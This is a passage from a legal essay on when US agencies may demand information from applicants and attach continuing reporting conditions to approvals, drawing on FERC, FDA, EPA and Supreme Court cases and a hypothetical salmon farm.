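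A 1992 speech by David Kessler, then the FDA's commissioner, hurt the agency's case. He had told paediatricians that the agency was "stuck" if an application covered only adults.

A single trial judge, Kennedy, made this ruling, and called the FDA's argument from its power over misleading labels "a close one". But Kennedy was applying *Chevron*, so the FDA lost under a standard more generous to agencies than the one it would face today. Drug companies had not brought the case and had "generally accepted" the rule, according to KFF Health News' *Bush Administration Says It Will Support Legislation to Enforce Pediatric Testing Rule*. The biotechnology trade association BIO observed in *Court Decision Invalidating FDA's Pediatric Rule* that such requests usually came informally from the officials reviewing an application, and striking down a formal rule would not necessarily stop them.

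Congress supplied the missing power in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. A company seeking approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of taking a drug must now submit data on children, but only for the uses it claims. The FDA can postpone the studies so adults don't have to wait for the drug, and must waive them in some cases, such as when there are too few patients to study. If a company fails to submit the data, the FDA may treat the drug as misbranded but may not withdraw its approval for that reason. Congress also stated that this requirement gave the FDA no authority to demand assessments of other uses or populations.

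In 2017 Congress went further for some cancer drugs. Under the current U.S. Code, a company seeking approval of a drug for an adult cancer may have to report on research relevant to childhood cancer if the drug acts on a molecular target that the two cancers share. The FDA needed a statute for each of these steps.

The questions an agency may ask depend on the finding that the statute requires, and they can go beyond what the applicant has proposed. Constitution had not proposed any of the other routes that New York asked about, but a less damaging route was relevant to whether the state should accept the damage from the chosen one. The FDA had to decide whether a drug was safe and effective for its labelled uses, and on Kennedy's reading it could decide that for an adult drug without studies in children. The Coastal Office has a good case for asking about disease at Calder's farms abroad,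 but it probably could not make Calder test whether the pens would also be safe for trout, which Calder has no plans to raise.

### Reasons the agency could not act on directly

Four people who controlled a bank in Lincolnwood, Illinois, wanted to own it through a holding company, mainly to save tax, and needed the Federal Reserve Board's permission. The Board refused because it thought the bank would still have too little capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. The Board had no day-to-day authority over the bank, which answered to another federal regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency, who had recommended approval after the owners improved their plan. An appeals court found that the reorganisation would not make the bank weaker and held that the Board could not refuse because of an existing weakness.

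The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two in *Board of Governors of FRS v. First Lincolnwood* (1978). The statute required the Board to consider the companies' "financial and managerial resources" in "every case", and Justice Thurgood Marshall saw no exception for deals that left those resources unchanged. Such an exception would force the Board to approve a company run by corrupt managers if the deal did not increase their corruption. Marshall also relied on the Board's long practice, which Congress knew about and had not changed. Between 1970 and 1975, the Board had persuaded 397 applicants to add $788 million in capital.

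Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, objected that the Board was using its approval as "a sort of lever" to make bank owners do what it had no authority to require. Agencies review transactions in advance because of their possible effects, and Stevens knew of no precedent for using approvals as "an all-purpose tool" for unrelated aims. He argued that if banks needed more capital, a general rule should cover all of them, not only those that happened to want a holding company. The last objection also applies to disclosure, because a regulator that relies on approvals can obtain it only from applicants.

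Marshall replied in a footnote that the deal would have created an unsound holding company, so the Board was preventing an effect of the deal. Stevens thought this reduced the case to a dispute about whether one company was sound. If Stevens was right about the footnote, *First Lincolnwood* gives little support to an agency that refuses an approval for reasons unrelated to what it was asked to approve.

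The case was about capital, not information, and the Board did not generally lack information powers. It could require reports from bank holding companies and examine them, as the U.S. Department of Justice (1990) noted in a later case. The decision can fairly be read to mean that if a statute makes a subject part of the approval decision, the agency may ask about that subject even though another agency regulates it. An agency that wants to go further should expect more resistance now than the Board met in 1978, because the majority relied on deference to the Board's view of its own powers. After *Loper Bright*, a court would look more closely for statutory words like "in every case".

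### Stalling

An agency can also keep asking questions and never decide. The delay may harm the applicant as much as a refusal would, and it leaves no order to appeal. The APA offers some protection by requiring agencies to decide licence applications "within a reasonable time" (section 558). It also requires an agency that denies a written application to give prompt notice and, in most cases, a brief statement of its grounds.

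Many licensing statutes set a deadline as well, but missing one can have very different consequences.

| Law | Time allowed | If the agency does not act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Drug statute before 1962 | 60 days | The application takes effect automatically |
| Clean Water Act certificates | A reasonable period, at most one year | The state loses its right to object |
| Drug statute now | 180 days to approve or offer a hearing | The drug stays unapproved, and the company can sue |
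| APA, where no other deadline applies | A reasonable time | The applicant can sue |

Deadlines are also somewhat flexible. The 180 days for reviewing a drug application run from its "filing", and the Code of Federal Regulations first gives the FDA 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to file. The FDA and the company can also agree to extend the review. The company has good reason to agree, because an agency that runs out of time can refuse the application for lack of information.

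At New York's request, Constitution Pipeline withdrew and resubmitted its application in 2014 and again in 2015. New York refused the certificate for lack of information 359 days after the second resubmission. The company argued that the state had taken more than a year in total and had therefore lost its right to object. The Second Circuit held that only the D.C. Circuit could hear that argument, because the Natural Gas Act sends complaints about delay there. Climate Case Chart's *Constitution Pipeline Co. v. Seggos* records that the company asked for a rehearing, arguing that the court should have waited for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to rule on the delay. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit held in another case, *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC*, that a state and an applicant cannot avoid the one-year limit by agreeing to withdraw and resubmit the same request. Although New York had been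 entitled to refuse for lack of information, the commission then found that it had waived its right to object by taking too long.

Congress gave companies a more specific protection when the FDA stops a drug trial. The FDA must confirm the order in writing and identify the information it relied on. If the company asks in writing to resume and supports its request with enough information, the FDA must answer within 30 days and give its reasons.

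An applicant with no such protection can sue under section 706 of the APA, which lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Since *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), the D.C. Circuit has considered whether Congress set a timetable, whether the delay endangers health or only costs money, and what other work the agency would have to put aside. The applicant doesn't have to prove bad faith.

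Winning such a suit usually gets the applicant a decision, which may be a refusal. The Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that a court can order an agency to act but cannot dictate the outcome where the law leaves it to the agency's discretion. An applicant who sues while relevant questions are unanswered may only be refused sooner. The applicant does better to answer every question that bears on the required finding, state in writing that the application is complete, and ask the agency to identify anything still missing and the standard that makes it relevant.

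## Attaching a continuing duty to disclose to an approval

An agency may know enough to approve an application but still need to know what the applicant does after approval. Once the Coastal Office grants Calder Fish a permit, it can no longer refuse the application, so it has to write any continuing duty to report into the permit itself. Its authority to do that is its *conditioning power*.

### Where the power comes from

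Congress often expressly authorizes agencies to attach conditions to approvals. Under section 7(e) of the Natural Gas Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) may attach to a pipeline's certificate "such reasonable terms and conditions as the public convenience and necessity may require". The Communications Act lets the FCC prescribe conditions that are "necessary to carry out" the Act. Neither clause mentions reports, but a duty to report is a condition, so its validity depends on whether it is reasonable or necessary for the purpose Congress named.

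Other statutes let an agency grant or refuse an approval but don't mention conditions, so the agency has to rely on an implied power to impose them. In *Section 9--Sanctions and Powers*, a chapter of a 1947 manual on the APA, the US Attorney General accepted that agencies may use implied powers.

The argument for an implied power works well for some conditions. If a salmon pen would harm wild fish with a single net but not with a double one, an office that couldn't require the double net would have to refuse a pen that a second net would make safe. Requiring reports is a little harder to justify this way, because a report doesn't protect fish by itself. The office has to show that it would act on what it learned, for instance by suspending the permit until Calder removed the sick fish.

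Agencies also make the simpler argument that a greater power includes a lesser one. If the office may refuse Calder's permit, they say, it may also grant the permit with a duty to disclose attached. Calder can turn the permit down and be no worse off than if the office had refused.

Courts accept this only in part, because few agencies may refuse an approval for any reason they like. Before the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Chicago, Milwaukee, St. Paul and Pacific Railroad Company* (1931), the railroad's counsel, John W. Davis, pointed out that if a commission made every finding its statute required and then refused without reason, a court could order it to approve. An agency that may refuse only for certain reasons can therefore, at most, set conditions that address those reasons. The FDA, for example, "shall" approve a drug if no ground for refusal applies, so it can't then demand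 a condition in exchange for approval.

A condition can also go further than a refusal, because it can make Calder do something that Congress never authorized the office to order. Refusing the permit only leaves Calder in the position it was in before it applied.

### Three Supreme Court decisions

The railroad that Davis represented had replaced one that became insolvent in 1925. Stockholders of the old company who wanted shares in the new one had to pay cash, and $4 for each old share went towards the costs of the reorganisation. That included $1.50 for the managers, committees and lawyers who arranged it. The new company needed permission from the Interstate Commerce Commission to issue its securities. The commission agreed, but required the company to hold the whole $4 per share until a court or the commission authorised payments.

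The statute let the commission set whatever conditions it thought "necessary or appropriate", and the government argued that excessive fees would damage railroads' credit. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the condition as it applied to the $1.50. Stockholders had agreed to those fees in a private contract, and neither railroad company was a party to it. The Court did not regard that contract as part of the commerce the commission regulated. The commission had already found enough reason to approve the securities, so it could not make the approval depend on a "collateral condition" beyond its powers.

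The Court relied partly on the Constitution's protection of property, and it took a narrower view of commerce than it would by the end of the decade. A court today might well find the fees within the commission's authority. The objection to collateral conditions has held up better than those parts of the reasoning.

The remedy was also bad for the agency, because the Court removed the condition but left the approval in place. The company had issued its securities before the courts ruled, and the government had warned that removing the condition would leave the commission with an approval it might never have given.

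The FCC did better in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). It licensed radio stations but could not license networks as such, and it objected to some of the contracts between stations and networks. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld rules under which the FCC would refuse a licence to any station with certain kinds of network contract, such as one that bound the station to a network for more than two years. The networks then had to change their contracts if they wanted licensed stations to carry their programmes. According to Middle Tennessee State University's account of the case, the ruling let the FCC regulate networks indirectly.

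The network contracts affected what a station could broadcast, and therefore how it would use its licence. The Court had seen no such connection between the reorganisation fees and the running of a railroad. An agency can probably use the same method to get information that someone else holds. The Coastal Office has no authority over the laboratory that tests Calder's fish, but it might refuse a permit to any farm whose contract with a laboratory forbids sharing the results with the office.

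The U.S. Supreme Court identified a limit to the FCC's method in *Regents of the University System of Georgia v. Carroll* (1950). Georgia's public university system owned an Atlanta radio station, but another company had run it since 1930 and kept most of the revenue. The FCC ruled that the university system had unlawfully given up control. In 1943 the university system bought the company out, promising its stockholders 15 percent of the station's net billings until January 1950.

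The FCC thought the price excessive and objected that the stockholders would go on profiting from an illegal arrangement. It refused to renew the licence unless the university gave the agreement "no further effect". The university repudiated the agreement in 1945 and got its licence the next year. The stockholders sued in a Georgia court and won about $145,000.

The Supreme Court let the award stand by seven votes to none. The FCC could require an applicant to change its situation before getting a licence, but it could not release the applicant from its duties to others. Justice Stanley Reed wrote that the FCC could choose "only within the scope of its licensing power", meaning it could grant or deny the licence (quoted in the trade magazine Broadcasting, 1950).

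So if Calder has promised its laboratory to keep the results secret, a permit condition may force Calder to break the promise without excusing it from paying damages. Whether Calder has a defence would depend on state contract law, as it did for the university. A company that expects a disclosure condition would be wise to include an exception for regulators in its contracts.

### Conditions that bypass another part of the statute

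The courts have worked out the limits of conditioning power in most detail for gas pipelines. Three sections of the Natural Gas Act deal with prices. Section 7 lets FERC attach conditions when it approves a new service. Section 4 requires a company that wants to raise a price to show that the new price is just and reasonable. Section 5 lets FERC lower an existing price, but only for the future, and only after holding a hearing and finding the price unjust or unreasonable.

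Gas shortages in the 1970s left Panhandle Eastern with spare room in its pipeline, and it agreed to carry gas for an industrial customer for $7,650 a month. FERC approved the service for two years and ordered Panhandle to use the income, less its direct costs, to reduce what its existing gas customers paid, because those customers were already paying for the pipeline.

The D.C. Circuit majority set this condition aside in *Panhandle Eastern Pipe Line Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1979). Judge Wilkey conceded that section 7(e)'s wording was "broad indeed" and might have covered the condition if the Act had not contained sections 4 and 5. But he reasoned that FERC would hardly need section 5 if it could lower old prices whenever a company asked to do something new. FERC could also skip the hearing and findings, and companies would lose the stable prices and protection from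 administrative delay that Congress had given them.

Chief Judge Skelly Wright dissented on this point, arguing that FERC had not changed any prices and had only decided what should happen to new income, which left Panhandle no better or worse off. He saw nothing in section 7(e) that limited conditions to the new service. The majority replied that existing customers would pay less than they otherwise would, and that this was a price change whatever FERC called it.

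The condition would have failed even on Wright's view. FERC had made Panhandle pass on its new transport income but not let it pass on the new transport costs, and Wright would have sent both orders back so that FERC could treat the two consistently. The majority also faulted FERC for assuming, without a finding, that prices set in 1975 still covered Panhandle's costs. An agency with clear power to impose conditions still needs evidence for the particular condition.

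The full D.C. Circuit reconsidered the rule in *Northern Natural Gas Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1987). Northern wanted to sell gas at a discount to buyers who might otherwise switch to oil. FERC approved the plan but ordered Northern to credit part of the revenue to customers who didn't qualify for the discount. A three-judge panel had struck down this condition, though it doubted the rule it was applying. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on that court, wrote for the panel that once FERC could set some prices under section 7, the only argument was over "how much" that section could override the others.

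The full court kept the rule by eight votes to two. FERC relied on *CATCO*, in which the Supreme Court had encouraged conditions on the starting price of newly certified gas. The majority answered that those conditions held a new price down only until FERC could review it under the other sections, so they protected the review Congress had designed. The condition on Northern, by contrast, replaced a price that had already passed review with one that hadn't.

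FERC also argued that the old prices were "before" it, because it had to look at them to judge the discount. The majority held that FERC could consider a company's whole price structure but could set only the price of the new service.

Chief Judge Patricia Wald, joined by Judge Abner Mikva, found no such limit in the text of the Act. She pointed out that the majority's alternative, a section 5 case, was the slow procedure that had led the Supreme Court to allow price conditions, and that the company could keep its windfall until the case ended. Wald also relied on *Chevron* deference, which *Loper Bright* has since ended. The majority found FERC's reading unreasonable even under *Chevron*, so the majority's rule is probably at least as secure now.

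A duty to report on a subject doesn't change the subject. There is therefore a decent argument that a reporting condition may cover anything the agency may properly consider, even if the agency has no power to change it, as long as the agency still has a decision to make.

### Doing indirectly what the agency can't do directly

National Fuel, another pipeline company, wanted to sell gas for a year to seventeen customers outside its system. FERC found that the public convenience and necessity required the sales, but approved them only on the condition that National Fuel open its pipeline to other sellers' gas on standard terms. FERC thought it unfair that National Fuel could use open pipelines to win other companies' customers while its own customers had less freedom to buy elsewhere.

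A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the condition without dissent in *National Fuel Gas Supply Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1990). FERC's lawyer had conceded that, on the facts of the case, section 5 gave the agency no authority to order National to open its pipeline. The court held that an agency without power to promote the public interest directly can't do so by attaching a condition to a certificate that already meets the statutory standard. After National objected, FERC had claimed that the sales were in the public interest only with the condition. The court dismissed this claim as "an afterthought" because FERC gave no reason for changing its position.

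The wording of the original approval can therefore decide the case. If the Coastal Office finds that Calder's pens are safe and then adds a reporting duty because reports would be useful, Calder can cite *National Fuel*. The office has a much stronger case if it explains in the approval why it could not have found the pens safe without the reports. That explanation would also help with the remedy. In *Northern Natural*, unlike the 1931 railroad case, the D.C. Circuit returned the application to the agency because the court could not tell whether FERC would have approved it without the condition.

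FERC tried a subtler method with Pacific Gas Transmission, which wanted to build a pipeline from the Canadian border to the Oregon-California border, where it would connect with the pipes of the company's parent, Pacific Gas & Electric. California's utility regulator controlled the parent's prices, and FERC believed those prices discriminated against competing gas shippers. FERC first barred construction until the companies fixed the problem. As demand for gas grew, it let construction begin but cut the new pipeline's allowed return on equity from 12.75 percent to 10.13 percent until the discrimination stopped.

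The lower figure was at the bottom of the range that FERC considered reasonable, and FERC argued that it had only set an interstate price, as it was entitled to do. The D.C. Circuit again ruled against FERC, without dissent, in *Altamont Gas Transmission Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1996). Congress had expressly left the regulation of prices like the parent's to the states. FERC had admitted that it cut the return to induce a change in a policy outside its jurisdiction, and the court would not let it pressure California this way. Justice Stevens had objected to similar leverage in *First Lincolnwood*, but he was in the minority.

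*Altamont* matters for disclosure because an agency can penalise an applicant for withholding information without refusing approval. Suppose the Coastal Office would normally allow Calder fifty pens but allows only forty until Calder hands over its payroll. The office may have the power to choose either number, but it needs a reason for its choice that is connected with wild fish.

The D.C. Circuit does not strictly bar agencies from doing indirectly what they can't do directly. A strict bar would abolish most conditions, since many agencies can give a company orders only through its permit. In another 1990 case, *American Gas Association v. FERC*, the court accepted that FERC may set conditions "with an eye to inducing changes" in transactions beyond its direct reach. In 1961 the Supreme Court let FERC's predecessor refuse a certificate for carrying gas because of a retail sale that the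 agency could not regulate. The sale might have raised wholesale prices, and state regulators could not have been expected to deal with that.

The D.C. Circuit reconciled these cases with *Altamont* on the ground that an agency may take account of a matter nobody regulates if it affects the agency's own work, but may not interfere in a matter that Congress has reserved for somebody else.

An agency with no express information power may have more room to impose a disclosure condition than an agency with a narrow power. If Congress let the agency demand records only after a hearing, a permit condition that dispenses with the hearing looks like *Panhandle*. If Congress never mentioned records, there is no hearing requirement to evade. But the agency can't safely rely on this, because a court may read Congress's silence as a decision to withhold the power, especially if Congress considered granting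 it and didn't.

### A four-part test

None of these opinions sets out a checklist, but together they suggest four questions to ask about a disclosure condition:

1. Does the agency have express or implied power to attach conditions?
2. Does the information bear on the approved activity and on something the agency may still have to decide?
3. Would the condition let the agency avoid a limit or procedure elsewhere in its statute?
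4. Does any law forbid the demand?

A condition should pass all four tests. Some possible conditions on Calder's permit show how the tests work, assuming that the Coastal Office can establish its power to attach conditions.

| Condition | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report every outbreak in the pens within a week | Lawful | The office can act in time to protect wild fish |
| Report outbreaks at Calder's farms abroad every year | Probably lawful if the farms share stock or methods with the pens | The link to local wild fish is weaker but real |
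| Report what Calder pays its staff | Unlawful | Pay has no bearing on wild fish |
| Hand over any record on request, where the statute requires a hearing first | Unlawful | The condition bypasses the hearing |
| Hand over copies of Calder's census reports | Unlawful | A statute forbids agencies to demand those copies |

The condition about farms abroad is the most likely to end up in court. After a few years the office will have Calder's record in its own waters, and the foreign reports may add little. So a condition that was reasonable at first can become hard to justify at renewal.

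### Reports that the approval depends on

A reporting duty is most closely linked to an approval when the agency could not lawfully have granted the approval without imposing the duty. This was the case in the California electricity crisis.

Under the Federal Power Act, wholesale electricity prices must be just and reasonable, and sellers must file them with FERC. In the 1990s FERC began to let some sellers charge market prices without filing each price in advance. FERC first had to find that the seller lacked *market power* (the ability to raise prices by holding back supply and keeping competitors out) or had done enough to limit it. The seller then had to report its transactions every quarter.

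California's wholesale prices rose sharply in 2000. The state complained to FERC and then went to court, claiming that consumers were owed up to $2.8 billion in additional refunds. It argued that the whole system of market pricing was illegal, because the Supreme Court had twice ruled that other agencies could not waive price filing just because a market was competitive.

In *State of California ex rel. Bill Lockyer v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2004), the Ninth Circuit upheld market pricing, but only because FERC combined its initial finding with enforceable reporting requirements afterwards. During the crisis, several large sellers had reported totals instead of individual transactions. FERC regarded this as "essentially a compliance issue" and told them to file again. The court held that the reports were an integral part of the approval, and that without them there was in effect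 no filed price. It therefore found that the power to order refunds for serious reporting failures was inherent in FERC's authority to approve market pricing.

The Federal Power Act expressly let FERC require the filings in *Lockyer*, so the case does not show that an agency can impose a reporting duty using only a power to approve. But an agency without an express power to require filings can use the same reasoning. Suppose the Coastal Office must find pens harmless to wild fish before it permits them, and its permits last ten years. Nobody can know in the first year what diseases will arrive in the eighth. The office can argue that it could find the pens harmless only because it would hear of outbreaks in time to act, so a permit that did not require reports would have been unlawful.

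That is probably the best argument available to an agency whose power to impose conditions is only implied. It also addresses *National Fuel*, because the permit would not have met the statutory standard without the condition. The argument is weaker when the permit has a shorter term or the activity is more predictable.

California's victory achieved less than it first seemed to. On remand, FERC required proof that a seller's market share was too large. The Ninth Circuit rejected this approach in *People of State of Cal. v. FERC* (2015) because it let sellers fail to report without consequence. FERC held another hearing, but by then some sellers had settled and only Hafslund and TransCanada remained in the case.

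In its *Order on Initial Decision* (2021), FERC agreed that both companies had filed deficient reports. But it found that the deficiencies had not hidden any manipulation or market power that led either company to charge unjust prices, so California had no basis for refunds. The state had filed its complaint nineteen years earlier. An agency that expects reporting problems should set out the consequences of a missed report in the approval itself, as far as its statute allows. Otherwise it may have to prove years later, without the missing information, what harm its absence caused.

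### Disclosure conditions as "sanctions"

Federal agencies must also comply with section 558(b) of the APA, which bars them from imposing a sanction, or issuing a substantive rule or order, "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The APA defines a sanction far more broadly than a punishment. The definition includes any "requirement, limitation, or other condition" affecting a person's freedom, as well as withholding relief and suspending or revoking a licence.

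A duty to send in weekly reports is a requirement that affects a company's freedom, so it almost certainly falls within the APA's definition of a sanction. That classification matters little, because section 558(b) also covers orders, and the APA treats licensing decisions as orders.

What counts as authority matters more, and the drafting history favours agencies on this point. A draft of June 1945 would have allowed only sanctions "as specified and authorized by statute". Read strictly, that would have required Congress to specify disclosure conditions before an agency could impose them. Congress dropped "specified" and changed "statute" to "law". According to *Section 9--Sanctions and Powers*, Congress intentionally chose "law" so that authority could also come from treaties, court decisions and "commonly recognized administrative practices". The House and Senate reports accepted that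 the authority could be general. A broad conditioning clause is therefore enough, and so is an implied power if a court agrees that it exists.

The manual deserves some caution, because the Attorney General's department defends federal agencies in court and had reason to prefer a loose reading. Its reference to administrative practices is the weakest part, because the Supreme Court said three years later, in *Morton Salt*, that an agency does not gain a power by exercising it unchallenged. An agency that can cite only its own practice of attaching reporting duties therefore has a weak response to an objection under section 558(b).

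If a company breaks a valid reporting condition, the agency usually can't revoke its licence at once. Section 558(c) requires written notice and a chance to comply first, unless the breach was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A company that has merely missed a deadline can often keep its licence by filing the report, but one that refuses to report probably can't, because its breach is wilful.

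The Attorney General thought that this protection did not extend to temporary permits, which gives an agency some reason to start with a temporary permit when it has doubts about an applicant. Renewal gives the agency limited leverage, because if a company with a continuing business applies properly and on time, its old licence stays in force until the agency decides. The agency therefore can't force the company to answer by letting the licence run out.

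## Constitutional limits and the protection of trade secrets

A disclosure condition can be within an agency's statutory power and still violate the Constitution. The *unconstitutional conditions* doctrine limits the government's power to make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even when nobody is entitled to the benefit. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), South Carolina refused unemployment benefits to a Seventh-day Adventist who would not work on Saturdays. She had no constitutional right to the money, but the Supreme Court held that the state could not make her choose between it and her religion. In *Lefkowitz v. Turley* (1973), the Court struck down a New York law that barred contractors from public work for five years if they refused to waive their privilege against self-incrimination.

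A company that relies on the unconstitutional conditions doctrine has to name a right that a direct order would violate. If Congress could order Calder Fish to report disease outbreaks, Calder loses no right when a permit requires the report. If a direct order would be unconstitutional, a court looks at the benefit the company gets in return, whether the government was free to withhold that benefit, and how closely the condition relates to it. The answers vary a good deal from one right to another.

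Companies that want the government's business usually lose these cases. Under a 2022 statute, makers of certain drugs must negotiate prices with Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, or pay a steep tax unless they withdraw from federal health programmes. The manufacturers argued that this made them give up speech, property and due process rights. Bullock's *From Constitutional Attack to Statutory Combat* counts at least eighteen rulings against them. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeals in May 2026, though Bullock points out that this does not settle the merits. A licensing agency can't rely too heavily on these rulings, because a company that leaves Medicare can still sell its drugs to everybody else, while a company without an approval often can't sell at all.

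### Monsanto's three batches of data

The leading case on approvals and trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until the EPA registers it. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the EPA. It objected to the agency using the data to assess rivals' products and releasing some of it to the public, but not to the agency reading the data to judge Monsanto's own products.

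The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's property depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch of data. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the Court's answer depended on when the data was submitted.

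Until October 22, 1972, the pesticide statute did not address what the EPA could do with an applicant's data. Monsanto pointed to the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority. The Court did not read the Act as a promise about how the EPA would use data in its own work. Monsanto therefore had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, and no claim, for data it submitted before that date. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed with this part of the ruling.

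From then until September 30, 1978, the statute let applicants mark data as trade secrets, and barred the EPA from publishing that data or using it to consider a rival's application without permission. Monsanto could rely on this guarantee, so the government would have to compensate it if the EPA now broke the guarantee.

After September 30, 1978, the statute expressly allowed the EPA to publish health and safety data. It also gave applicants ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, and payment from rivals who later relied on their data. Monsanto knew these terms when it applied, and could have kept its secrets by selling the pesticide only abroad. The Court found no taking, because Monsanto had submitted the data voluntarily in exchange for registration, on known conditions that were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

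The government's liability therefore came from its own promises. An official who promises secrecy to get data from an applicant may commit the agency to paying for any later disclosure, while an agency that announces its terms in advance is much safer. Even a company with a good claim usually gets money rather than an order stopping the disclosure, since the Court required Monsanto to seek compensation first.

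The reasoning about voluntary submission had appeared earlier, in *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1977). Westinghouse, which built nuclear reactors, had challenged a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule on when the agency could publish companies' confidential papers. Judge John Gibbons wrote that a voluntary submission by someone seeking a licence "can hardly be called a taking". The Supreme Court used almost the same words in *Monsanto* and cited his opinion.

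Gibbons also thought a taking could occur only if the NRC forced a company to hand over papers. The NRC could not enforce its own subpoenas, so every submission looked voluntary, which helped the agency against the property claim.

### Whether permission to sell is a benefit

Later courts have been less willing to treat permission to sell a product as a government benefit. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if that might improve public health. The state relied on *Monsanto*, arguing that companies accepted this condition by selling cigarettes there. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, struck down the publication scheme. The judges in the majority did not agree on all the reasoning, but the lead opinion did not treat permission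 to keep selling a lawful product as the kind of benefit Monsanto had received.

The Supreme Court took the same approach in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year, without a guaranteed payment. The government argued that growers who objected could sell their grapes for other uses. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that selling produce was not a special benefit that the government could hold for ransom. He distinguished *Monsanto* because it concerned information about the hazards of dangerous products, and raisins are not dangerous.

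*Horne* narrows *Monsanto* without overruling it. An agency has a strong case if the product is dangerous, the approval exists to control the danger, and the information concerns that danger. It has a harder case if the legislature forbids something ordinary mainly so that an agency can demand something in return for permission. The Coastal Office can rely on *Monsanto* when it asks for Calder's disease records. It would have more trouble if it wanted to publish Calder's recipe for fish feed, unless the feed might harm wild fish.

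*Horne* also concerned physical goods that the government took away, whereas a company that discloses a secret still has the information. Courts have so far treated the two differently. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to explain large price rises to a state agency, which may publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Lucy Koh, declined to treat every such publication as automatically a taking. It applied the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and all three judges rejected the manufacturers' claim.

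Oregon had never published anything that a manufacturer claimed as a trade secret, although manufacturers had made more than 10,500 such claims by the end of 2023. The trade association PhRMA was challenging every possible use of the provision, which is harder than challenging an actual disclosure.

PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. One question in its petition, as listed in SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. PhRMA (2026) contends that, under the Ninth Circuit's ruling, drug manufacturers never can. If the Court took the case and agreed with PhRMA, regulators could no longer answer a property claim just by pointing to a long history of regulation. *Monsanto*'s treatment of the 1972 data would be hard to defend. Its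 treatment of data submitted after 1978 might survive, because it rested on published terms and a real exchange.

### Permits to build

Property owners have stronger protection when they need a permit to build on their land. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a family replace a beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Supreme Court required an "essential nexus" between such a demand and the harm that would justify refusing the permit. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), it added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the project's effects. *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both requirements to demands for money and to cases where an agency refuses a permit because the owner won't agree to its demand. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) extended them to conditions set by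 a legislature.

The Supreme Court has not applied these rules to a demand for information, and they probably don't apply to an ordinary one. *Koontz* covers demands that would be takings if the government made them directly, and governments routinely require reports without paying for them. *Monsanto* required only a rational connection to a legitimate interest, which is a looser test than *Dolan*'s proportionality. The majority in *Nollan* also distinguished *Monsanto*, reasoning that a pesticide registration is a government benefit but the right to build on your own land isn't.

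A landowner might have a decent constitutional argument against a planning agency that demanded the right to publish a valuable trade secret in return for a building permit. Calder's argument would be weaker because it doesn't own the sea. An agency would still be sensible to meet the *Nollan* and *Dolan* standards, because a demand that relates to the harm, and is no larger than the harm justifies, will also tend to satisfy the statutory limits on conditions.

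### Inspections and self-incrimination

Asking for documents in an application rarely raises a serious problem under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, because the applicant can decline and withdraw. A permit condition that lets officials enter and read the company's records whenever they like is more likely to raise one.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed police to inspect a vehicle junkyard without a warrant because the state closely regulated that trade. The Court set three requirements for such inspections: a substantial government interest, a need to inspect without a warrant, and a statute that tells owners what to expect and limits what inspectors may do. The third requirement is hard for an agency to meet if its statute doesn't mention inspections.

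*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception harder to use. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck this down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. The Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards. It did not think that needing a licence was enough to add hotels to the list, because a great many businesses need one.

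Treating Calder's acceptance of the permit as consent to inspections would make *Burger* almost pointless, since any licensing agency could get the same consent on its application form. The Coastal Office would do better to specify which records it may see and when, and to let Calder contest a demand before losing the permit.

Corporations don't have the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, so it matters less to most companies. A sole trader does have it, but under the *required-records rule* it doesn't protect records that the law requires a business to keep. The rule applies if the government's purpose is essentially regulatory, the business would customarily keep such records, and the records have some public character. The rule doesn't cover a form aimed at people whom officials already suspect of crimes.

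### Making a company speak

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and a company doesn't lose that right merely because it needs a licence. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the notice was probably unconstitutional. Some lower courts had given less protection to speech by licensed professionals, but Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, objected that this would let a state reduce a group's rights "by simply imposing a licensing requirement".

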